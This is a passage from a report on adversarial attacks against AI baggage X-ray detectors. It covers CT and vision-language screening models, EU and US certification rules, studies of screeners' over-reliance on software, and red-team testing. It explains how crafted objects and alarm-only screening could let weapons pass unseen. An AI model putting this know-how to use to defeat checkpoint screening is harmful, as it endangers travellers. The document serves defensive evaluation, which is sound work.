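
### 3D scans

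CT removes much of the overlap between objects that a single-view attack can exploit. In an ideal reconstruction, an object elsewhere in the bag doesn't alter the knife's voxels, the small cubes that make up the 3D image. An attacker would have to produce a misleading 3D shape rather than alter a single 2D image.

But a 3D detector is still a neural network that uses each voxel's surroundings to identify what is there. An object could therefore affect the detection of its neighbour without changing the neighbour's voxels, just as X-Adv's objects affected detection of the knife in flat scans without covering it. Real reconstructions also contain artefacts, so they separate objects imperfectly. The search found no test of adversarial objects in 3D baggage scans, so it is unknown how far an attacker could exploit these weaknesses.

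The evidence on ordinary 3D detection is also fairly thin. Wang, Bhowmik and Breckon (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection*, describe their work as the first to apply deep 3D networks to baggage CT. Their best network recognised 98.9% of bottles and 97.5% of handguns in volumes that people had cut out of the scans, with false-alarm rates of about 1.5%. Finding the items in whole bags was harder, with average precision of about 76 for bottles and 88 for handguns.

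For these scores, Wang and colleagues counted a box as correct at an overlap of 0.1, instead of the 0.5 usual for flat scans, because errors multiply in three dimensions. If a box of the right size is off by a fifth of its length in one direction, the overlap is 0.67, but if it is off by a fifth in all three, the overlap is 0.34. At the 0.1 threshold, it can be off by 43% in every direction and still count. That is accurate enough to tell a screener where to look, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those for flat scans. The experiments also used only 305 bags with bottles and 267 with handguns, all from one scanner model. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2020, so the results should be read as a starting point rather than a measure of what CT software can do today.

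### Newer detectors, hidden items and unfamiliar scanners

Even on flat scans, detectors are now much more accurate than the ones X-Adv attacked. In their 2025 comparison, Cani and colleagues trained ten detectors on six public collections. These are some of the mAP50 scores:

| Detector | OPIXray | EDS, unfamiliar scanner | PIDray, one item in view | PIDray, deliberately hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
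| YOLOv8 | 86.8 | 54.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| YOLOv8 with DOAM | 79.0 | 42.2 | 87.0 | 70.2 |
| YOLOv8 with LIM | 79.1 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| DINO | 92.8 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 68.4 |
| Co-DETR | 92.8 | 65.3 | 90.4 | 74.1 |

DOAM and LIM are the X-ray-specific components that had given little protection against X-Adv. Here they made YOLOv8, a modern detector, worse on all six collections, even without an attack. Cani and colleagues think that components designed for older networks don't fit well into YOLOv8. A manufacturer might reasonably leave them out, in which case X-Adv's results for DOAM and LIM would be less relevant to current products.

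DINO and Co-DETR are transformer-based. In the camera studies, attacks designed on another model reduced DINO's performance much less than that of other detectors, although a different transformer-based detector did very badly when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The same might be true for luggage X-rays. But the camera attacks were digital changes or flat patches, and nobody appears to have tried solid objects against a transformer-based X-ray detector.

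The EDS column averages the same six pairings of training and test scanner that Heidari and colleagues used. Scores depended heavily on the pair. YOLOv8 trained on the second machine scored 61.9 on the third but only 45.4 on the first. Here too, there are no same-scanner scores for comparison. Results also varied by collection, with knives among the easiest items in CLCXray and among the hardest in EDS.

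The hidden items in PIDray come closer to an attack, because people concealed them on purpose. But nobody optimised the hiding places against a detector, so PIDray is a much milder test than X-Adv. Co-DETR did best on unfamiliar scanners, beating YOLOv8 by nearly 11 points, but YOLOv8 beat it by almost 6 points at finding the hidden items.

### Training for consistency across scanners

*CRaFT-XDet* tries to solve the scanner problem in training. Its authors, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, want the detector to rely on features that mean the same thing on every machine. They divide the training scans into groups e and minimise

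average(Lₑ) + λ₁ · average(‖∇Lₑ‖²) + λ₂ · Σ P(k) Lₖ

Lₑ is the detector's error on group e. The gradient ∇Lₑ measures how much that error would change if one rescaled the detector's output for that group alone. Suppose the gradient is +2 for one group and −2 for another. The average is zero, so ordinary training would not rescale the output, although each group would have a lower error at a different scale. The squared gradients average 4, so the second term penalises this difference between groups. The third term averages the error over background types k, weighted by how common each is.

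The public collection SIXray doesn't record which machine made each image, so the researchers sorted its scans into five groups by the appearance of the background rather than by scanner. A group may reflect a scanner's colours or just a common kind of clutter.

*CRaFT-XDet* reports an mAP50 of 93.9 on SIXray and, without retraining, 88.5 on OPIXray and 81.7 on HiXray. There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Cani and colleagues describe SIXray as containing guns, knives and tools, and HiXray as containing laptops, phones, power banks, water and similar items. The two share no categories, and *CRaFT-XDet* doesn't explain how a detector trained on one could name the items in the other. It also reports scores for handcuffs and lighters in SIXray, which has neither label. One entry in its bibliography still contains a note to replace placeholder details.

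Even if the reported scores are accurate, they don't show how much the consistency training affects performance on unfamiliar scans. Removing it lowered the score on SIXray from 93.9 to 92.8, but the paper doesn't report the same comparison for OPIXray or HiXray.

The robustness tests use random disturbances. During training, the researchers blur scans, add noise and mask random areas. Afterwards, they alter individual pieces of the network's internal representation and record how much the prediction changes. The largest change was about 0.028, compared with 0.030 before they added the consistency training, so no single piece matters much in either case. But an adversarial object can change many pieces at once, in whatever combination does the most damage.

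Averages of this kind cannot rule out a deliberate attack. Suppose passengers might carry any of 1,000 different objects beside a knife, and the detector fails with just one of them. In random tests it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Against an attacker who has found that object, it fails every time. Adversarial training addresses this by searching for the worst case during training:

minimise E[ max L(x + δ) ]

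The maximum is over all the changes δ that an attacker could make, and consistency training doesn't include it. *CRaFT-XDet* includes a theorem about its method, but the theorem's ideal detector averages over backgrounds, weighting each by how often it occurs. An adversarial object is a background that almost never occurs, so it gets almost no weight. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of groups.

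Consistency might help an attacker. If detectors for every scanner rely on the same outline of a blade, an object that disrupts that outline on one machine may also disrupt it on the others. This is speculation, but a small experiment could test it.

Adversarial training has worked better, though mostly in pictures of people. *PBCAT* (2025) trains a detector on patches combined with small changes across the picture. In videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, an ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, while the version trained with PBCAT found them in most frames. Other researchers had designed the clothing earlier, so it was not made to defeat PBCAT.

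*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that clothes designed on an undefended detector, or on one with a different defence, succeeded against an adversarially trained detector only 5% to 8% of the time. The researchers then optimised one set of clothes against several detectors together, including the adversarially trained one, and broke multiple defences. An X-ray defence likewise needs to be tested with new objects designed against the defended detector.

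### Screening models that use language

An ordinary detector can report only items from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes a scan and a question, such as whether the bag contains a battery and where, and answers in words. One network turns the image into numerical codes, a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In principle, such a system can describe items its makers never listed and give a screener reasons for an alarm.

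STING-BEE, presented in 2025, adapted the general model LLaVA to baggage scans using STCray, a collection with 21 kinds of prohibited item. In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that STING-BEE's training relied too much on multiple-choice questions. They trained their own model on 52,124 scans with written descriptions, covering 28 kinds of item. On multiple-choice questions about scans, OneFocus averaged 72.8% and STING-BEE 47.8%. The general model behind OneFocus scored 56.9% without any X-ray training.

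About half of the improvement came from only 3,000 artificial scans with heavily overlapping items. Without them, the average was 64.7%. The researchers made these scans by adding the attenuation exponents of an item and a bag, which follows the physics more closely than blending two images. The same method could produce training scans that contain adversarial objects, but the researchers did not try this.

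OneFocus is much weaker at locating items. Its mAP50 was 32.2 on the researchers' own test scans and 18.5 on PIDray. The detectors that Cani and colleagues tested scored about 80 to 90 on PIDray, but they had trained on it, which makes the comparison unfair to OneFocus. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such models are inherently weak at precise localisation and confuse overlapping items because they rely on the image's overall context. OneFocus correctly answered 69.7% of questions designed to mislead, such as whether a bag contains a laptop when it may not.

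The model also loses accuracy on unfamiliar data. Trained without any STCray scans, it scored 48.0 on STCray's questions, well above the general model's 32.5 but below the 52.8 of STING-BEE, which had trained on STCray.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested their models against an attack. The search for follow-ups to X-Adv found no attacks on language-based screening, but it did not look for them specifically, so this is weak evidence that none exist. Some known attacks on vision-language models would probably fail here. For example, printed instructions that a robot reads and follows would hardly show up in an X-ray image. Solid objects are a more plausible threat, because the language model receives the scan only through an image network. If an object distorts that network's output, the written answer may also be wrong. A model that relies on overall context might be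 less sensitive to a small object near the knife, or it might be easier to mislead by changing the rest of the bag. Measuring this would require the controls that X-Adv's physical tests lacked, starting with unoptimised objects in the same bags.

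## Automated detection at security checkpoints: rules, testing and human screeners up to 2026

The experiments with adversarial objects tested X-ray software on its own. At a real checkpoint, a screener may still find a knife that the software missed, if a screener looks at the image.

The same detection software can be used in two ways. It can advise screeners by drawing boxes on the images, in which case a screener examines every image, marked or not. Or it can clear bags, so that screeners look only at images in which the software found something. The industry calls this alarm-only screening. If an attack hides a knife from software that advises, a screener still examines an image of the knife, without a box around it, but under alarm-only screening nobody sees the image.

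### What European rules allow

For about ten years, EU rules have allowed software to clear cabin bags. The 2016 text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets detailed rules for airport security, required either a screener to view each image or "auto clear software" to analyse it. This rule applied to both ordinary X-ray machines and explosive detection systems, which are scanners that automatically raise an alarm for explosives.

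The European Commission later narrowed the permission in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. An airport may use automated prohibited item detection instead of a screener only with an explosive detection system, and a screener must resolve any alarm the software raises before the bag goes through. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changed other rules, including those on access control, vehicle checks and airport supplies, but did not change when software may replace a screener.

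X-Adv's physical tests used single-view scans, and at EU airports a person has to look at every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. Explosive detection systems for cabin bags generally use several views or CT, and nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial objects against them. The known weakness therefore largely concerns different machines from those allowed to operate without a person looking at every image.

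### What checkpoints use in 2026

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation, coordinates laboratory tests of security equipment. As of July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed software from two developers as meeting its Standard 1 for prohibited item detection. SeeTrue's software, added in January 2026, runs on CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan. Smiths Detection's software, added in April 2026, runs on the company's own CT scanner.

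*Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm* (Bielby, 2024) reported an earlier national approval, in October 2024, and SeeTrue (2026) dates its own Dutch approval to April 2025. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the company's 2026 approval covers alarm-only screening. Clearing bags without a screener viewing their images is therefore an approved use of a current product, though the approval doesn't show how many airports do this.

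In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs most checkpoints. David Pekoske, then its head, told Congress in April 2024 that AI detection of prohibited items was not yet in use there, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). CDO Magazine quotes him as saying that the agency wanted it because constant image review tires officers out, and he expected days with 3.1 million passengers and well over 6 million images.

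The hardware has since spread. There were 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports on 6 July 2026, according to a TSA spokesperson cited by the travel magazine AFAR. This count doesn't show how many of them run software that detects knives and guns, since a CT scanner can work without it. In August 2026, Smiths Detection announced that its prohibited-item software had passed a TSA certification. According to the company's announcement, published in Airport Improvement as *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026), the software picks out the images that need an operator's attention. The company does not say there what happens to the other images.

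The US government's account is also ambiguous about whether officers look at every bag. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), its paper for a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes deep-learning software that lets officers "focus on alarmed bags". That could mean they still glance at the rest or never see them. The government also promises human oversight for complex or ambiguous cases, with AI supporting officers' expertise, not replacing it.

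US law doesn't obviously settle the matter either. The U.S. Code's *Screening passengers and property* requires federal employees to carry out the screening, with some exceptions, but that clause doesn't require a person to look at each image.

Canada's screening authority, CATSA, was still planning a trial in late 2025. Its *Beyond the Checkpoint* lists a smoother process and possibly fewer searches as the hoped-for benefits. The UK government told major airports to install CT scanners by June 2024 and later gave several of them more time. Airports can use CT scanners whether or not a screener looks at every image, so having one doesn't show which procedure an airport follows.

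In China, where European rules and approvals do not apply, security staff X-ray bags at metro and railway stations as well as at airports. Metro operators have to screen rush-hour crowds within minutes, which gives them a strong reason to automate more of the inspection. Cani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, in general, people still did most of the inspection at airports, customs, post offices and public venues.

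### What a certificate measures

The US Government Accountability Office's *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019) describes a detection standard as listing the items a machine must detect, the minimum share of them it must find and the maximum rate of false alarms. Unlike mean average precision, the detection and false alarm rates apply to a system with its threshold already set.

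The EU has three standards for prohibited item detection software, but the Commission does not publish the decision that contains the details, including the numerical requirements. These are secret because a published minimum would help a smuggler choose an item. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how demanding Standard 1 is, or how it differs from the other two.

ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes the European tests, in which laboratories assess each product by a common method. Member states receive information about the product's performance, but the public sees only a list of products that passed. Six countries, including the UK, contribute to the programme, and the TSA joined as an associate in June 2025. National authorities approve the equipment. ECAC states that its own evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, although companies and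 trade magazines often write of "ECAC certification". Within the EU, a pass makes a product automatically eligible for the "EU Stamp" that new equipment needs.

A pass is valid only for the exact configuration that the laboratory tested. ECAC's list specifies the scanner model, the algorithm version and even the trays. This is sensible, because detectors can perform much worse on an unfamiliar scanner, but it also complicates defence. A manufacturer that retrains its detector on adversarial objects has produced a new version, which may need another evaluation. A shorter route exists for changes that ECAC's management group confirms don't affect detection. The Smiths entry records one such change in May 2026, about six weeks after the product joined the list. But a retrained detector is supposed to detect differently, so it may not qualify.

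A minimum detection rate is an average over the bags in the test. If those bags contain no adversarial objects, even a high rate doesn't measure how well the system handles them. The public EU rules come closest to addressing such objects in their section on explosives. Explosive detection systems must work regardless of the material's shape, position or orientation, and must raise an alarm when an item prevents them from detecting explosives. For prohibited item detection software, the public text requires only that it can detect such items and indicate them with an alarm. Even the explosives clause about items that prevent detection might not cover adversarial objects like those in X-Adv, which left the knife visible, if laboratories apply it only to things that block the view.

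American officials are developing a test strategy that checks whether algorithms respond to actual threats or to irrelevant details, according to an ICAO paper. They also plan to use physics-based artificial images, which allow precise and repeatable experiments. An adversarial object is an irrelevant detail that changes the detector's answer, so these tests could easily include adversarial objects. Neither the paper nor the European documents mention them. None of these public texts requires adversarial tests, though the secret parts may.

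### The EU AI Act and airport scanners

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 14 requires human oversight and lists as a risk "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article applies directly to airport scanners, because products covered by the civil aviation security law, Regulation 300/2008, are exempt from most of the Act's duties. Under Article 102, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for approving and using security equipment that contains AI.

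"Take into account" is a weaker duty than "comply with", and it binds the Commission rather than the manufacturer. A scanner maker would have to test for adversarial objects only if the Commission put such a test into the aviation rules. The test would most naturally go in the unpublished decision that already contains the software standards, so the public might never learn of it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but aviation security would still depend on its own rules.

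### How screeners respond to the software

Knowing that a person looks at every image isn't enough to predict how many of the items missed by the software that person will find. A Swiss group led by David Huegli (also spelled Hügli) has studied this in several experiments with professional airport screeners. The software in these experiments detects explosives, so the results are indirect evidence about software that detects knives and guns, though the screener's job is much the same in both cases.

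Two measures describe how screeners use such software. Compliance is the share of images with an alarm in which the screener also reports a threat. Reliance is the share of images without an alarm that the screener clears. Ideally, screeners would comply with correct alarms, overrule false ones, and notice threats the software missed.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 screeners a simulated task with software of varying reliability. When the false-alarm rate was 20%, only about three in ten alarms were correct, and screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The researchers recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half are correct.

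At a real checkpoint, the share of alarms that are correct is likely to be far lower for weapons. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, and that the software finds 90% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 5% of other bags. Among 100,000 bags, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 500 is correct. Alarms for pocket knives and scissors are more often correct, because people leave these in their bags by mistake more often than they try to smuggle weapons.

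In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger also studied what happens when the software misses an item. They divided 100 screeners into three groups. One group worked without software, one had software and relatively simple images, and one had software and images of packed bags. Each screener judged 384 test images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The software marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of images.

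Screeners missed most of the bombs that the software had not marked, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the software. This casts doubt on any plan that depends on people to catch the software's mistakes. But at a hit rate of 75%, the software left only four bomb images unmarked per screener, so one or two unusually hard images could have strongly affected the result. Screeners also ignored many of the alarms when the bags were packed.

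Software can also mislead screeners by marking the wrong place. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 112 screeners and analyses the results of 99. The software again marked 75% of the bombs, and it also raised 32 wrong alarms in each group's 534 test images. One group saw all the wrong alarms on harmless bags, another saw them all on bags that contained a gun or knife, with the box around something else, and a third saw a mixture. Screeners missed more knives when the box was in the wrong place, even though the researchers had warned them that this could happen.

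This result matters for adversarial objects because X-Adv's usual attack produced many high-confidence false boxes. A false box helps security if every alarm leads to a bag search. But if the screener can dismiss the alarm on screen, the box can draw attention away from the knife. An attack that sets off many false alarms could therefore still work against a human screener.

An airport can avoid part of this problem by searching every bag that raises an alarm. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) compared this procedure with having screeners judge the alarms on screen, and with screening without detection software. Automatic searches gave the best detection of explosives, but also slightly more false alarms for the system as a whole. The 2022 and 2025 studies also favor automatic searches, although the 2025 study offers clear instructions to screeners as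 an alternative. Neither measure helps with a bag that raises no alarm.

Software may well be better than people at finding prohibited items in ordinary bags. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) compared the decisions of inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 scans, with an expert as referee. Of the 8,627 scans that should have been rejected, the inspectors wrongly cleared 840 (9.7%) and the model 339 (3.9%). But the model also wrongly rejected about 20% of harmless scans, compared with about 5% for the inspectors.

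None of the 840 scans that the inspectors missed were among the 339 that the model missed, so on these figures the two together caught every item, which is implausible. The study's categories include no scans that both wrongly cleared, perhaps because the expert did not check the scans that both had cleared. The inspectors missed 10% of the items that the model found. If they also missed 10% of the items that it didn't find, roughly 38 items got past both. The true number is probably higher, because the same items are likely to be hard for both.

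### Fake threats and undercover tests

Airports measure their screeners' performance with threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that many airports use it. Real threats are so rare that screeners become inclined to clear everything, and they almost never learn whether they were right. Projection makes threats more frequent and gives immediate feedback. According to the 2022 paper, about 2% to 4% of images then contain a threat, including those from undercover tests.

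Projection could also measure over-reliance on the detection software. If the computer inserts the fake knife after the software has run, no box marks the knife, and the test measures how often screeners find what the software missed. If the computer inserts it before, the software may mark it, and the test measures the screener and software together. An airport could learn more by using both methods and keeping separate scores. With alarm-only screening, however, screeners do not see unmarked images, so they cannot be tested on them.

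In undercover "red team" tests, investigators try to carry simulated weapons or explosives through a checkpoint, which tests its equipment, staff and procedures together. The US results that have become public are poor. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners had missed the items in 67 of 70 tests, a figure repeated by The Verge Today. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that checkpoints had failed more than half the time in a new round of tests. Their source said "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the failure rate was 80%.

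John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee that the TSA's own tests had given similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The testers knew the system and aimed at its weak points, so these numbers don't measure how many weapons ordinary passengers get through. An attacker who prepares an adversarial object would probably do the same, which makes the tests more relevant here than routine statistics. But the tests predate the new scanners and software, and they include failures outside baggage screening.

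Official figures are seldom available. GAO left the results of the TSA's undercover tests out of the public version of a 2019 report because the TSA considers them classified or sensitive.

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 on an inspector general's audit that had used red-team tests at US airports. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The final report came out on 1 November 2025, and the agency had 90 days to respond, but the inspector general wrote in a memo of 4 March 2026 that his office had still received no response. The article covers checkpoint screening in general and gives no result for detection software, but it shows that a red-team test can fail to improve security even when it finds a problem.

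### A worked example

How many prohibited items get through during an attack on detection software depends greatly on the screener, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software misses 10% of prohibited items and a screener who looks at every image misses 20% of those, so 2% get through. If an attack raises the software's miss rate to 60% and the screener works as before, 12% get through. This rises to 24% if screeners relax when no alarm sounds and miss 40% of the unmarked items, and to 60% if nobody looks at unmarked images.

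| Who looks at images without an alarm | Items that get through, no attack | Items that get through, attack |
|---|---|---|
| A screener who misses 20% of unmarked items | 2% | 12% |
| A screener who misses 40% of unmarked items | 4% | 24% |
| Nobody | 10% | 60% |

The attack multiplies the risk by six in every row. The screener reduces the number of items that get through but doesn't change the ratio.

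The example assumes that every correct alarm leads to a search that finds the item, and that every attacker has a working adversarial object in the right position. It also assumes that the attack affects only the software, and that the screener finds the same share of unmarked items whether the software missed them by chance or because of an attack.

The first assumption is optimistic, as the cry-wolf experiments show. Let m be the share of items that the software misses, h the share of those that the screener also misses, and c the share of correct alarms that the screener dismisses. The share that gets through is then

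m · h + (1 − m) · c

If screeners dismiss 10% of correct alarms, the first row of the table changes from 2% and 12% to 11% and 16%. Without an attack, the software had flagged most of the items that get through. A checkpoint with this problem would gain more from searching every bag that triggers an alarm than from using a detector that resists attack.

An attack could raise or lower the screener's miss rate. The ordinary items that software misses are often at awkward angles or behind other things, which makes them hard for people to spot too. An adversarial object can make the software miss a knife that is in plain view, and people should find such knives more often. But the added objects also clutter the image, and a false detection box can distract the screener. Nobody has measured how screeners perform on bags with adversarial objects, so the 20% and 40% are guesses.

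### Does the screener contain the risk?

Layered screening is the main reason to think that adversarial objects are a limited threat today. An attacker has to fool a detector that they probably can't inspect, using an object that has to stay in position, and a trained screener then has to miss both the knife and the object. Liu and colleagues made this point about human inspectors in 2023, and it still applies wherever a screener examines every image, as EU rules require for ordinary X-ray machines.

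Automation weakens the argument in two ways. In alarm-only screening, people look only at bags that set off an alarm, so nobody looks at a bag in which an attack has succeeded. When software only advises, a person still checks every bag, but the 2022 experiment suggests that people who work with good software become poor at noticing what it misses. Screeners rarely see such software fail, which contributes to the problem.

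There is also a good case for automation, even if it makes attacks more effective. In the earlier example, alarm-only screening cuts the number of images that people examine from 100,000 to about 5,000. Screeners could spend far longer on each image, and Pekoske's concern about fatigue would largely disappear. Software that misses 10% of items may also be better than a tired screener.

Whether software or a human screener misses less then depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a screener working without software misses 20% of all smuggled items. Software that clears bags without a screener misses 10% of items smuggled without an adversarial object and 60% of those smuggled with a working one. If a is the share smuggled with a working one, the software misses 10% + 50% · a overall, which is less than the screener misses as long as a is below 20%. The actual share is almost certainly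 far below that at present, since no real case appears to be publicly known.

Averages can mislead, however, because most prohibited items in cabin bags belong to people who forgot about them. Airports care much more about the few passengers who intend harm, who are also the most likely to prepare an adversarial attack. A procedure can therefore reduce the number of knives on aircraft while making it easier for the most dangerous passengers to bring one aboard. For that group, the right comparison is between 60% and 12% or 24%.

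The 60% is a round number for an attack that works well, and no tests of airport software support it. If adversarial objects have little effect on CT software, the screener's role in stopping them matters much less. Regulators have approved alarm-only screening without any published evidence on how large that effect is.

### Practical responses

The cheapest way to find out is for manufacturers and laboratories to attack their own systems. They have full access to the software and scanner, so they can look for worst cases that an outsider would struggle to find. A useful red-team test would count misses at the threshold that airports use, and would include the unoptimised objects that X-Adv's physical tests lacked. Forty bags, each with a knife, would be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 10% (about 4 knives missed) from one of 60% (about 24).

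Showing that a system is safe takes more work. Even if the software finds the item in all of 60 attacked bags, the true miss rate for that attack could still be as high as about 5%, and a different attack might succeed more often. Laboratories would have to repeat the test as attack methods improve, which is difficult to reconcile with a certificate for a fixed configuration. In 2019, GAO urged the TSA to check that its machines still meet detection requirements after deployment. Such checks could include regular adversarial tests.

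The second stage of a red-team test should include screeners. Researchers could scan bags with and without adversarial objects and show the images to professional screeners, some with the boxes the software actually drew and some with no boxes. The measurements could replace the guesses in the worked example. The Swiss group's experiments provide a design for this.

Tuning an object to fool the software does not help an attacker if an officer selects the bag for a random search and opens it. But random searches have little effect on a single attempt. Searching 5% of the bags that the software clears, and finding the item every time, would reduce the share that gets through from 60% to 57%. Over ten cleared bags, the chance of at least one search is 40%, so random searches do more against repeated smuggling, or against someone who wants to test an object first.

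A random sample of cleared images could go to screeners instead. That takes seconds per bag, so an airport could check a larger share. If screeners looked at 10% of cleared images and found 80% of the items in them, the share of items that get through would fall from 60% to about 55%. The greater benefit is that screeners would stay in practice with unmarked bags, and the airport could use threat image projection in these images. If the sample included every bag on which two different detectors disagreed, screeners would catch more attacks for the same effort, unless the attack fooled both detectors.

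A second view or a 3D scan limits what an attacker's object can do, but only tests can show by how much. The CT scanners now arriving at airports are an opportunity to run these tests before airports depend on alarm-only screening.

Attacks are harder to design without access to the detection model, so developers and airports should protect the trained network, its training images and its confidence scores, and watch for anyone who repeatedly scans similar bags. According to ICAO, the TSA wants an open system to which third-party developers can contribute. That may produce better detectors, but it also means more companies hold sensitive files.

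In an October 2026 audit, inspectors found that the TSA had not secured privileged computer accounts and did not consistently disable the accounts of people who had left, according to FedScoop's *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*. The TSA has since begun monthly reviews. The audit covered the agency's computer systems in general, and nothing in the report indicates that anyone obtained a detection model.

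Secrecy is not enough protection on its own, because transfer attacks sometimes work without access to the target. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from testing commercial software. Regulators could give vetted laboratories access to this software under confidentiality rules and publish only whether a product passed an adversarial test, not the objects or scores. ECAC already publishes its other results in this form.
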